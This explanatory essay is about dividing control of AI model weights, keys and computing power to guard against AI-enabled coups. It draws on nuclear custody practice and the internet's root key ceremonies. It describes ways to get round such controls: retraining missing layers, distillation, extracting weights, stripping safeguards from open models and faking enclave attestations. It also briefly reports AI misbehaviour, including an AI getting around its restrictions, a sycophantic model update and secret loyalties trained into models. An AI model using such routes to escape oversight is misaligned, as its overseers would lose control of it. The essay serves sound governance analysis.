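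Forethought considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, planning and hacking. Leaders could use such systems to replace their staff with AI workers loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and gain an advantage nobody else could match.

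Among other safeguards, Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission before anyone can use a version of a model without its usual restrictions, and building security that holds even against senior executives. It also mentions international arrangements like the wartime Quebec Agreement, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against others without each other's consent. It admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power. Splitting the model would make that harder, because a leader who abolished the permission rule would still lack the parts that others held.

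### The weights as the fissile core

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and in this comparison they correspond to a warhead's fissile core. They are the expensive part to produce, and computers can't run the model without them. Dividing the weights among custodians is closer to South Africa's reported practice of keeping each device's uranium in two halves than to the American practice of withholding whole cores.

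A typical model is a series of layers. Each layer does a calculation with its own weights and passes the result to the next, so the simplest way to split a model is to give different layers to different custodians. The holder of the other layers may be able to train a replacement for a missing one, which is an important difference from a missing half of a core.

### Model completion

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind measured how much training it would take to restore a model's original performance from only some of its weights. They wanted an arrangement in which every party has to consent each time anyone trains or uses the model.

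In one example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest, and neither sees the other's weights. To train the model, Alice runs an input through her layer and sends the result to Bob. Bob finishes the calculation, compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts his layers. He then sends back the information Alice needs to adjust hers.

Martic and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, who has all the training data and every weight except the missing ones. They called the attacker's task "model completion" and defined its hardness as a ratio:

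hardness = training steps needed to restore the model to a given performance ÷ training steps originally needed to reach it

If the original training took 100,000 steps and the attacker needs 40,000, the hardness is 0.4. It can't exceed 1, because an attacker can always start from scratch. The measure is defined by the fastest retraining method that exists, but the researchers tried four. They retrained the whole model or only the missing part, and in some tests also gave the missing part extra capacity or different starting values.

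In each experiment, the researchers trained a model, reset one part of it (usually a single layer) to random values, and counted the training steps the model needed to recover. Two of the models, AlexNet and ResNet50, recognized objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other three learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A3C and Rainbow played Atari video games, and IMPALA performed tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds.

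The table shows how much training it takes to restore one missing part, as a share of the original training. Each range runs from the easiest part to restore to the hardest. The figures are medians of several runs, using the better of the two main retraining methods. "Halfway" means halfway from the untrained model's performance to the model's best.

| Model and test | Full performance | Halfway |
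|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 39–44% | 6–18% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34–36% | 2–9% |
| A3C, Atari | 11–66% | 6–42% |
| Rainbow, Atari, past experience kept | 39–52% | 25–34% |
| Rainbow, Atari, past experience lost | 70–71% | 49–58% |
| IMPALA, DeepMind Lab | 39–51% | 28–62% |

Martic and colleagues conclude that full recovery takes about 40% as much training as the original model did in many settings. An attacker willing to accept a worse model could often get one with much less training, especially with the image models.

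The models that learned by trial and error were harder to complete, probably because a model with a missing layer can also no longer generate useful experience to learn from. Rainbow stores a record of its recent play, and an attacker with that record needed far less retraining. The custodian of a missing layer should therefore protect such records too.

### Why size matters little

The number of missing weights had little effect on how much training it took to restore them. A3C's largest layer contains 93% of its weights, and restoring it took about a third of the original training. Restoring the first layer, which contains less than 1% of the weights, took about two-thirds. A3C's output layer for choosing moves is slightly larger than the first layer but took 29%. In IMPALA, restoring a layer with 432 weights took 44% of the original training.

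The researchers also built a small and a large AlexNet, with about 7 million and 55 million weights, and found no significant difference between them. The type and position of the missing layer mattered more. Early layers were often harder to restore, perhaps because every later layer depends on their results. ResNet50 has shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers, which may explain why the missing layer's position mattered less in that model.

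Custodians therefore can't judge their power by the share of the weights they hold. If Alice holds one layer and Bob holds all the others, Bob needs to replace only Alice's layer, while Alice would have to replace nearly everything. If several custodians each hold some layers, security depends on how hard it would be for the largest group likely to collude to replace the layers it lacks.

Martic and colleagues warn that their figures are upper bounds, since faster methods probably exist. Their appendix gives one reason to think retraining could be faster. Training usually starts with large corrections to the weights, and performance tends to jump when it switches to smaller ones. For AlexNet, the researchers made the first switch after 60,000 batches of images in the original training and after 30,000 in the retraining. Whichever layer was missing, AlexNet needed half the original training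 to get 90% of the way to its best performance. This suggests that the figure partly reflects when the researchers made the switch, and that an attacker who switched earlier might have finished sooner.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that an attacker who has recovered some layers of a small image model needs substantially less data to train an equivalent one.

### Parts that stop fitting together

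*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) still listed shared governance of models as an unsolved problem. The most direct later work on splitting the weights comes from Pluralis, a research lab that wants many participants to train and own AI models together.

Pluralis has a commercial motive for splitting a model's weights. In its *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, participants own a share of the model in proportion to their contribution to training. That share would be worth little if any participant could leave with a full copy, so the lab wants no participant ever to hold the complete weights. Pluralis reports that it is now conducting open training runs with many participants.

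Even if each participant receives only a few layers, a dishonest one could eventually collect them all by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name to receive different layers. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, tried to prevent this by making parts collected at different times incompatible.

A simplified version with single numbers shows how. Suppose the first part of a model passes the number 6 to the second. The holders choose a random number, 5. The first part multiplies its result by 5 and passes on 30, and the second divides by 5 to get 6 again. Later the holders choose 2 and apply it on top of the 5, so the first part passes on 60 and the second divides by 10. A thief who combines the older first part with the newer second part gets 30 ÷ 10, which is 3 instead of 6. The real method uses large grids of random numbers, builds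 them into the weights and then discards them.

Long and colleagues tested this on models with about half a billion and one billion weights. After 10,000 such changes, the models performed as well as before. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the larger model by about 3% and increased its memory use by about 10%.

They then joined pieces of the larger model from different times. The combined model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train an equally good model from scratch. This is a stronger result than the 40% in the 2018 experiments, because this attacker had a piece for every layer and still needed most of the computing. But both figures come from models far smaller than today's leading ones, and a cleverer attacker might need less computing in both cases.

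Long and colleagues describe an attack that takes far fewer resources. In the simplified example, a thief who saw the same input pass between the parts as 30 and later as 60 could work out the missing factor of 2. They think the need for identical inputs makes this attack impractical and easy to block. They ran all their tests on one machine and assumed most participants are honest. If one organization secretly ran computers for every part at once, it would have the whole model immediately.

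### What joint calculation costs

Spreading layers over several computers otherwise adds fairly little overhead. Long and colleagues cite Petals, an earlier system of this kind, which could produce up to about six tokens (words or parts of words) a second with a model of 70 billion weights. But each custodian has real weights and can use them as a head start in retraining.

Secure multiparty computation avoids this. It lets several parties calculate jointly on numbers that none of them can see, using a relative of the secret sharing that protects keys. Suppose a weight is 7 and the arithmetic again starts over at 0 after 16. One custodian holds 11 and the other holds 13, which add up to 24, and 24 wraps around to 7. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. To multiply the weight by 2, each custodian doubles their own share. The results, 22 and 26, wrap around to 5 and 9, which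 add up to the correct answer, 14.

Some steps require the custodians to exchange messages, and a large model has many such steps. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, reports that PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per token with three parties. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that, even for a small network, going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds.

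*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made a leading two-server method 1.24 to 1.5 times faster on fairly small language models. The system is meant mainly to hide the user's request, and it treats the weights as public unless the operators choose otherwise. It also assumes that the two servers do not collude.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a rough example, someone hides the number 3 by adding a secret number, 100, and sends 103 to a server. The server doubles it to 206 without having access to the 3, and the sender subtracts twice the secret number to get 6. Real schemes are far more secure and can handle the other operations a model needs. If the weights are encrypted, a company could run the model on its own machines but would need the key to read the answers. Martic and colleagues point out that several parties could share that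 key to keep control of how the company uses the model.

In 2018, researchers estimated the computational overhead of homomorphic encryption at more than 1,000 times that of ordinary calculation, and ruled it out for training large models. The overhead of running a finished model has since fallen quickly. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running BERT-Base, a small language model, in about 25 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with roughly ten minutes reported for an earlier system.

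In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 8 billion weights, which took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one advanced processor. With a different method, You and colleagues did a similar task in about 95 seconds on one processor of the same type and 25 seconds on eight.

Custodians would need more computing time than these timings show. Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable, so the company running the model can still use it alone. Custodians would need the weights encrypted. The output of an encrypted layer is also encrypted, so each later layer has to combine encrypted data with encrypted weights. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains that multiplying two encrypted values takes substantially more computing than multiplying an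 encrypted value by a readable one.

| Method | What one custodian holds | Measured speed | How others could do without a custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers on different servers | Real weights for some layers | Up to about 6 tokens a second, 70 billion weights | Retrain the missing layers |
| Multiparty computation | Shares that look random | About 5 minutes per token, 7 billion weights | Collude, if enough of them pool their shares |
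| Homomorphic encryption | A share of the key | 25 seconds to process a short prompt, 8 billion weights, with the weights left readable | Collude, if enough of them pool their key shares |

Custodians who only need to approve a few exceptional uses, such as running a model without its restrictions, might accept a delay of minutes, but a company that serves millions of people could not. Splitting by layers is the only one of these methods close to practical for everyday use, but it protects the weights least.

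### A veto that lasts

Custodians of a split AI model would keep their power to refuse for longer than custodians of nuclear warheads do. Guards at a warhead depot lose that power once a crew has the warhead attached to its delivery system. A model split by layers needs every custodian's server to produce each token, so a custodian who becomes suspicious halfway through a plot can still stop the model by switching off their server.

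But a custodian can refuse sensibly only if they know what the model is doing. A custodian who holds a middle layer sees long lists of numbers and can't easily tell a student's homework from plans for a coup. A popular service also receives far too many requests for a person to read, so the custodian would have to let nearly all of them through automatically.

The cryptographic methods can make this worse. Much of the research aims to keep users' requests private from the companies that run the model, but custodians guarding against a coup would need the weights hidden and the requests visible. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes that homomorphic encryption can protect either the weights or the requests, so this arrangement is possible. The custodians would then need staff or software to examine the requests, and a rule for which ones to refuse.

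A split model also stops working if one custodian's server fails, so Long and colleagues have several participants hold copies of each part. Like spare parts in a nuclear arsenal, the copies make an outage less likely but give a plotter more people to approach.

Splitting a model among many anonymous participants can leave nobody in control of it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights of such a model, which could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a shutdown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants should monitor the model's behavior. A government that wanted a few accountable custodians would have to choose them and make sure they could stop the model.

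### Copies

The comparison with a fissile core is weakest in one respect, which is that weights can be copied. A state that moves a core to another organization's vault no longer has it, but a company that gives layers of its model to other custodians may keep a complete copy, and they would have no reliable way to check. If separate parties train the model from the start, as in the example of Alice and Bob, nobody ever has a complete set of weights to keep. However, most companies would be starting with a model they had already trained.

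Stolen weights are also hard to recover. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own computers, after outside tests found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose weights anyone can download, because people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. A thief with a full set of weights could likewise make as many copies as they liked.

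Pluralis's changing weights help against a thief who collects the parts slowly, but not against someone who has already copied the whole model, because the parts of a complete old set still work together.

### Imitation and open models

A plotter may not need the weights, because anyone who can query a model can train another model on its answers. This is a form of distillation, which companies often use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Queries can sometimes also reveal a small part of the original weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes recovering one layer of several OpenAI models from their responses, with the company's permission.

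It is less clear how close an imitation can get. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of such attacks, cites a failed attempt to imitate ChatGPT by further training open models. That failure is weak reassurance now, because both the models being copied and the open models an imitator can start from have improved a great deal. The review also suggests that copying one ability may be easier than copying them all. In one experiment, an imitator of an image classifier did better with the same number of questions when it had to learn only some of the categories. Someone planning a coup might likewise need to copy only a model's hacking ability.

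An imitator has to ask the real model many questions, so custodians could partly defend against imitation by limiting each user's requests and refusing suspicious ones. But the users they most need to limit may be the company's own staff, who have legitimate reasons to run the model heavily.

Open-weight models are an easier substitute, since nobody has to steal or imitate anything. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best of them are 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed models. People who download such a model can remove its safeguards with further training, and its developer can't stop them. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, applies this to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. It predicts that rivals and eventually open models will match those abilities, so a smaller group could attack important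 digital systems.

The nuclear equivalent would be free public access to last year's fissile cores, a problem that custodians in Pakistan and India do not face.

### Is delay enough?

The main counterargument is that replacing a missing part is expensive. Long and colleagues put the cost of training the largest models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If a model cost $300 million to train, 40% of that would be $120 million and 60% would be $180 million, more than most thieves or extremist groups could spend.

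That reply is weaker against the people Forethought worries about most. The head of an AI company may already control the chips, the training data and the staff, much like the attacker in the 2018 experiments, who had everything except the missing weights. Retraining a large model would still take time and tie up a lot of computing power, and colleagues or auditors might notice, particularly if the company has to report how it uses its computers, as Forethought recommends.

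Delay is useful if somebody can act during it. A plot that depends on surprise could fail if the plotters had to wait several months for a replacement layer, as long as the other custodians raised the alarm when asked for their parts. But this protection weakens as training gets cheaper. If the cost of training an equally good model halved every year, a layer that costs 40% of the original training bill to replace today would cost 10% of it in two years.

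Open models would defeat the purpose of splitting a model's weights for some kinds of coup but not others. A small group might try to seize power by having far stronger AI than everyone else. An open model doesn't give them that advantage, because their opponents can download it too. Splitting the best model would therefore still deny them the lead, and even a six-month lead could matter if the technology is moving fast. A leader might instead try to replace reluctant soldiers and officials with obedient machines, which only requires a model good enough for those jobs. Once an open model is that good, the leader can use it without asking any custodian of the best one.

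## Splitting keys and computing power: working practice and proposed designs

The methods that involve custodians in every answer a model produces are either slow or fairly easy to get around. A company could instead encrypt the weights and divide the key, or let another party control the computers. Dividing a key is an established practice, and one of the best-documented examples protects the internet's domain name system.

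### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .org and .com. Anyone who could forge that list might redirect much of the internet's traffic, so the root zone carries digital signatures that other computers can check.

Two organizations share the signing. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds the key signing key and uses it only to sign other keys. The American company Verisign holds those other keys and signs the list with them. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who helps control one organization's key from helping control the other's.

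PTI keeps its key in tamper-resistant devices that can sign with it without revealing it. The devices are in locked safes at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year PTI takes one out for a key ceremony, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends a file of the keys it wants signed for the next quarter, as CircleID (2023) explains.
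2. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open the safe room.
3. Two safe controllers open one safe each. The first safe contains the signing devices and the second contains smartcards in deposit boxes.
4. Three of the site's seven crypto officers unlock their boxes. Each box needs two keys, and according to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), the officer has one and PTI's side has the other.
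5. The participants insert the three officers' cards into the device, one at a time, to activate it.
6. They check that the file is the one Verisign sent, and the device signs it. The signatures go back to Verisign.

At least seven people in four roles must take part. The crypto officers are volunteers from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign who live in different countries. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to stay for as long as the device is active. The policy also sets and publishes a single PIN, 11223344, for every card, so the PIN adds no protection and security depends on who can reach the cards.

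A separate group of seven outsiders holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups. Any five of them can restore that key if every device fails, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

PTI states that if 5% of the trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude would be less than one in a million. That figure assumes they are independent, but the administrator, the witness and the two safe controllers all work on PTI's and ICANN's side. If their employer told all four to cooperate, only the outside officers could stop them. At the same 5% rate, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about one in 270. The actual risk is lower, because those three would also have to find one another and travel to the site unnoticed. Still, the check depends on the outsiders much more than it would seem from their filling only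 three of its seven places.

### A broken safe and a pandemic

For ten years, the participants solved any problem with the ceremonies the same day. Then two ceremonies within three months did not go to plan. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), by Kim Davies, then PTI's president, describes both.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff were replacing the locks on a safe when it failed to open. The combination worked, but the bolt did not move. The staff could not see inside, and at first had to consider whether the controller had forgotten the combination. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and triggered the safe's anti-burglary mechanisms. The crypto officers had flights to catch, and if they left, PTI would have had to reassemble them at an unknown later date. The ceremony took place four days late.

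IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), the operator's notice at the time, noted that the Virginia site was a complete replica and could have taken over. A second site is a good backup when a safe breaks, but it doesn't help when too few officers are available.

The pandemic caused that shortage in April. The officers lived far apart to make collusion harder, and now they could not travel. Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from such an event. With its board's approval, ICANN had officers send their keys to different members of its staff in the Los Angeles area. Seven people, all employees of PTI or ICANN, went into the building. The officers watched by video and could interrupt.

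For one day, then, a single employer had every item needed to use the key. The outsiders could no longer veto its use and could only object in public. That may have been enough, because thousands of engineers depend on the key and would have noticed an accusation from an officer, but it was not the kind of check that the rules describe.

The staff also signed nine months of material instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year, and released it in three-month portions. This resembles a government giving its officers authority in advance in case it loses contact with them. Signing in advance prevents a failure to act, but it leaves somebody holding approvals that no custodian will review again. PTI's current policy allows advance signing only if executives at both Verisign and PTI approve it.

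Small deviations are common. A crypto officer wrote for LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, that the 57th ceremony was the first in two years with no exceptions to the script.

Davies explained that the design mainly guards against secret access, because PTI can replace a key once it knows someone has accessed it. An AI company has no such remedy once its weights have leaked. PTI replaced the key on schedule in October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says that some systems reported problems and that the old key will be revoked in January 2027. The new key had been public since January 2025, so this orderly change took 21 months. An emergency change would be faster but more disruptive.

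### Approval inside AI companies

The stricter security that Anthropic introduced for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included two-party authorization for access to the weights. Under such a rule, a disloyal engineer or a thief who takes over one employee's account still needs a second person's approval. But this is an internal control, and both approvers presumably work for Anthropic. If so, it restrains executives only to the extent that the approvers are willing to defy them.

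OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents. OpenAI aims to develop these documents into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's process for reviewing training runs. A colleague from outside the training team looks for flaws in the team's argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the team has to respond. The documents then go to senior reviewers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them.

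The dissenting report gives OpenAI's reviewers the best case against the run, alongside the argument for it, so they can base a refusal on more than suspicion. A guard at a nuclear depot, by contrast, can check whether an order is genuine but usually has no way to judge whether it is wise.

The research team and the reviewers who can veto its runs still answer to one chief executive, as Pakistan's warhead guards and missile units answered to one general. The veto should stop an overconfident research team, but it would be much weaker against a chief executive who wanted the run and was prepared to replace anyone who objected. The guidelines give an internal oversight body, such as the company's Safety and Security Committee, access to the documents, and auditors are supposed to see enough to test them. This access doesn't include the power to approve or reject the documents, but a dismissed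 reviewer would at least leave a record that someone else could find.

A company could give one of the vetoes to an outsider, but it would usually object that outsiders leak secrets and do not understand the work. For access to weights, an outside custodian could approve copying without receiving the weights, just as PTI's crypto officers approve the use of a key without ever seeing it. The objection is stronger for a training run, since an outsider has to learn a good deal about the model to judge the risks.

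### Encrypted weights in a secure enclave

Outside approval does little to constrain a company that can run the model without it. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides data and programs even from the machine's owner, is one way to make that approval necessary.

The company would first encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among, say, five custodians, any three of whom could restore it. The custodians might include the company, an auditor, a university and a government agency. To run the model, the company loads an agreed program into the enclave. The processor produces a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the exact program. Each custodian checks that the report matches the program they accepted earlier and, if it does, sends their share of the key, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it. Once three shares have arrived, the enclave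 decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering requests at close to normal speed. When the program ends, the enclave erases the key, and the company needs new approvals to run it again.

The custodians here have more control than a missile crew's guards because they approve a particular program. That program might keep a log that the company cannot edit, refuse to run without the usual restrictions, or shut down after a week. If the company changed one line of the program, the report would be different, and the custodians could withhold their shares of the key.

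The arrangement depends on people outside the group of five. The processor's manufacturer vouches for the report, so it could issue false credentials that make an ordinary computer look like an enclave. The manufacturer is effectively a sixth custodian who can bypass the other five. The company may also have kept an unencrypted copy of the model, unless it trained the model inside enclaves from the beginning or let inspectors watch the training computers closely.

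Attackers with physical access to the machine have defeated some enclaves. A company that owns the building has that access and plenty of time to attempt the same. PTI's signing devices meet demanding standards for tamper resistance, but PTI also keeps them in sealed bags, inside safes, in a room that no one may enter alone. Enclaves holding a powerful model would need comparable protection, which would be hard to provide for thousands of processors that technicians have to repair.

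### When a cloud company owns the machines

Many AI companies rent computers from cloud companies. The AI company has the model's weights, the cloud company has the machines, and running the model requires both. On paper, this already looks like a warhead and a missile held by different parties.

A cloud company can refuse a customer by closing its account or switching off the machines, and its contracts usually forbid some kinds of use. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data.

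Microsoft has refused to let a powerful customer, a state agency, use its cloud services for a particular purpose. It acted on a newspaper's investigation, after the use had gone on for some time. Its promise not to read customers' data is good for most purposes, but it meant the company could not act as a custodian until someone else told it what was happening.

Encryption makes it harder for a cloud company to monitor how a customer uses a model. Laboratories have good reason to run their models in encrypted enclaves on rented machines, to prevent the cloud company's staff from stealing the weights. But the enclaves also prevent the company from seeing what the customer is asking the model to do. The company can still see how many processors the customer is using and how much electricity they draw, which might reveal a large training run.

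The other difficulty is that a large laboratory can rent from several cloud companies, and some laboratories are building their own data centres. A laboratory with a second supplier can do without the first, much as Russia can do without Belarusian launchers because it has its own. Moving a large model takes effort, so a refusal would still cause delay. Where one company both develops the model and owns the machines, as Google does, there is no second party to refuse.

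The cloud company also has commercial reasons not to refuse, especially if it has invested in the laboratory. Its reputation and possible liability for what happens on its machines give it a reason to refuse a request that would cause a public scandal. They give it less reason to refuse when a customer's own executives are plotting in secret, because the plot would not be exposed until it was too late. A contract could give the cloud company a clearer duty by requiring it to ask for a second signature, from the laboratory's board or an auditor, before it provided an unusually large block of processors. The company would not have to read anything to meet this requirement.

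### Chips that need a licence

The second way to divide control of computing power is to build the check into the chip. A licensed chip would run at full speed only if it had a recent permit. Each permit would name the chip and state how much computing it allowed and when it expired. Several parties would have to sign it, and the chip would count the signatures before accepting it. A serial number would stop the owner from using a permit twice. When the permit expired, the chip would slow down or stop.

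In this design, the owner physically possesses the machine, and the licensors can only withhold a code. This is closer to an electronic lock on a warhead than to storing the warhead separately. The design's value depends on how hard it is for the owner to break a lock on a machine in their own building.

A 2025 proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees is meant to make controls on AI chips harder to defeat. It would pair each chip with a security processor that checks the chip's activity against a set of rules, and seal both in an enclosure that responds to tampering. Changing the rules could require agreement from several parties, such as the governments that had signed a treaty.

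Parts of this already exist. Many chips will not start unless their basic software carries the manufacturer's signature, and checking several signatures instead of one would be a fairly small change. The complete system would be harder to build. In 2025, Reuel and colleagues called many of the tools in their survey "hypothetical and speculative". They listed as open problems anti-tamper hardware, the enforcement of limits on computing, and workload classification, which means telling what kind of calculation a chip is doing. Until someone solves the last of these problems, licensors can limit how much computing an owner does but have little control over what it is for.

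If permits last 30 days, a licensor who becomes suspicious may have to wait up to 30 days for a refusal to take effect. Daily permits would shorten the wait to at most a day, but for a data centre with 100,000 chips, each licensor would have to sign 100,000 permits a day, which would require software. In practice, people would approve a project once, and the software would keep renewing its permits until someone stopped it.

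Opponents raise the serious objection that a failure at the licensors' end could halt every model running on these chips, including ones that hospitals and power companies might depend on. Longer permits reduce that risk but weaken the check, which is the always/never dilemma again. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware for monitoring large developers could also be used to spy on people who use chips legitimately. That abuse would be less likely with several licensors in different countries than with a single government, provided the rules also stopped any one licensor from collecting the data.

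Chips sold without the mechanism would keep working for years. A plotter could collect them, though they would become less useful as newer chips outperformed them.

### Which actions can wait for signatures

A state's procedure for approving the use of a nuclear weapon can be slow because it is needed once, if ever, whereas a company uses its AI model all day, far too often for people to approve each answer.

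PTI and Verisign face the same problem with the root zone. The root key is used only a few times a year, at ceremonies that bring together seven people and that ICANN starts planning six months ahead. Verisign signs the root zone every day with keys it activates without outside help. The ceremonies still limit this daily signing, because each signature PTI produces is valid for at most 21 days. If Verisign misused its key, PTI could decline to sign another.

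An AI company could divide its actions in a similar way. The frequencies in the table are rough guesses.

| Action | How often | Could it wait for several people? | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | A few times a year | Yes, for weeks | No |
| Copying all the weights to another site | Monthly or less | Yes, for a day or more | Only if it can find and delete every copy |
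| Starting a large training run | A few times a year | Yes, for days | Yes, by stopping the run and deleting the model |
| Changing the model's standing instructions | Weekly or more often | Usually, for hours | Yes, but not what the model did in the meantime |
| Answering a request | Constantly | No | Rarely |
| Stopping the model | Rarely, and urgently | No | Yes, by restarting it |

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case for joint approval. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer gives limited access first and watches how people use the model before deciding whether to publish everything. Staged release suits joint approval because the approvers would have some evidence to consider before signing.

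Standing instructions are the text that a company gives its model before every conversation. They are short, but they need careful handling. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the instructions without authorization and bypassed its review process, and it promised checks to keep employees from making unreviewed changes. Users noticed this crude change within hours, but an instruction to favour a particular official in small ways might go unnoticed for much longer.

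However, companies change these instructions often, and an outside custodian who had to approve every small edit would soon approve them all without careful review. It might be enough to send outsiders only the changes that remove a restriction or give some users special treatment. Somebody would have to sort the changes first, and a plotter would try to have theirs classified as harmless. Publishing all instructions that contain no secrets would let the public check the sorting.

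Requiring joint approval for rare acts does not cover everyday use. An executive who already has access to an approved model, running under approved instructions, can ask it for help with a plot as often as they like without needing a signature. Only monitoring the requests would catch this, and automated systems would have to do most of the monitoring.

### Starting and stopping

If any one of several custodians can act alone, misuse becomes more likely and failure to act becomes very rare. That rule would be frightening for launching a missile but may be very good for pausing a computer program, because a mistaken pause usually wastes some time and money. It makes sense to require joint approval for starting something dangerous, but a single person should often be able to stop it.

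OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system for stopping model output on the company's research computers. The system tracks every job in which a model produces output and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can raise an alarm or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers running the model find that it no longer has permission and refuse. The 35-second delay occurs because those computers keep a temporary record of recent permissions, which takes time to expire. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. If Control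 Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs lose their permission until it is working again. By November, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models.

Like Feaver's assertive control, the system fails safe when it loses contact with the central authority, but the loss is a few hours of research rather than a country's ability to retaliate.

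The halt is quick only once a person or monitor has decided on it. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, writes that OpenAI had reason to revise its procedures after an AI got around its restrictions and an alert failed to bring the expected stop. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time.

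Control Room is a good safeguard against a misbehaving model, but it was not designed to restrain OpenAI's leaders, who decide what counts as grounds for a halt and can presumably lift one. It also works by refusing permission, so it would not stop a copy of the weights running on computers that don't check for permission.

An outside custodian could also have a stop button. A rival, a government or an extortionist could abuse it to shut down a service that millions of people need, and a plotter might halt the models that defenders were using. Shared rules can limit this risk. For example, one custodian could stop the model for a day, but a second would have to agree to keep it stopped for longer. Restarting early could require several people, including someone from outside the company.

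Stopping a model also differs from cancelling a launch because the model may already have acted. Halting an agent prevents its next command but does not recover a file it sent half a minute earlier.

### Deadlock, coercion and emergencies

When several custodians have to agree, they may fail to do so. Five of the seven crypto officers at a site would have to refuse or be absent to prevent a ceremony. If five did refuse, the existing signatures would eventually expire, and computers that check them would start rejecting the root zone. In 2020 PTI considered removing the signatures as a last resort. The officers' veto is awkward to use because it would harm the people they are supposed to protect.

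An AI company is in an easier position. If approvers cannot agree on a new training run or a change of instructions, the model they last approved stays in use. The company would object that competitors without such rules will get ahead. A delay of a few days matters little for a training run that takes months, but repeated delays could matter a great deal. Deadlock would be more dangerous if the approvers could not agree on how to repair a serious flaw in a model. Allowing one person to restore any version the group had previously approved would deal with most such cases.

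Coercion is harder to guard against. The officers live in different countries, so no single government can easily threaten enough of them. But both of PTI's sites are in the United States, and a government that seized a building would also have the safes inside. PTI's main protection is holding its ceremonies in public. It streams and records them and publishes the script, so an officer acting under threat would be watched by people who know what should happen next. AI companies could publish a record of who approved what and when, even if the weights and the reasons stayed secret.

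But publicity helps them less than it helps PTI. Once engineers know that somebody has misused the root key, they can stop trusting it. If a government forced three custodians to release a model's weights, it would still have the weights even if everyone found out the same day. Using custodians in several countries and making each wait two days before releasing a share would give courts and colleagues time to intervene, but it would also delay honest requests.

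Almost every arrangement of this kind also has an emergency override. Under PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if the crypto officers cannot come and the signatures are about to expire, staff are to drill open the deposit boxes, film the event and sign statements about it. Staff had already drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned. If neither site is available, staff are to make a temporary key on another device and publish it.

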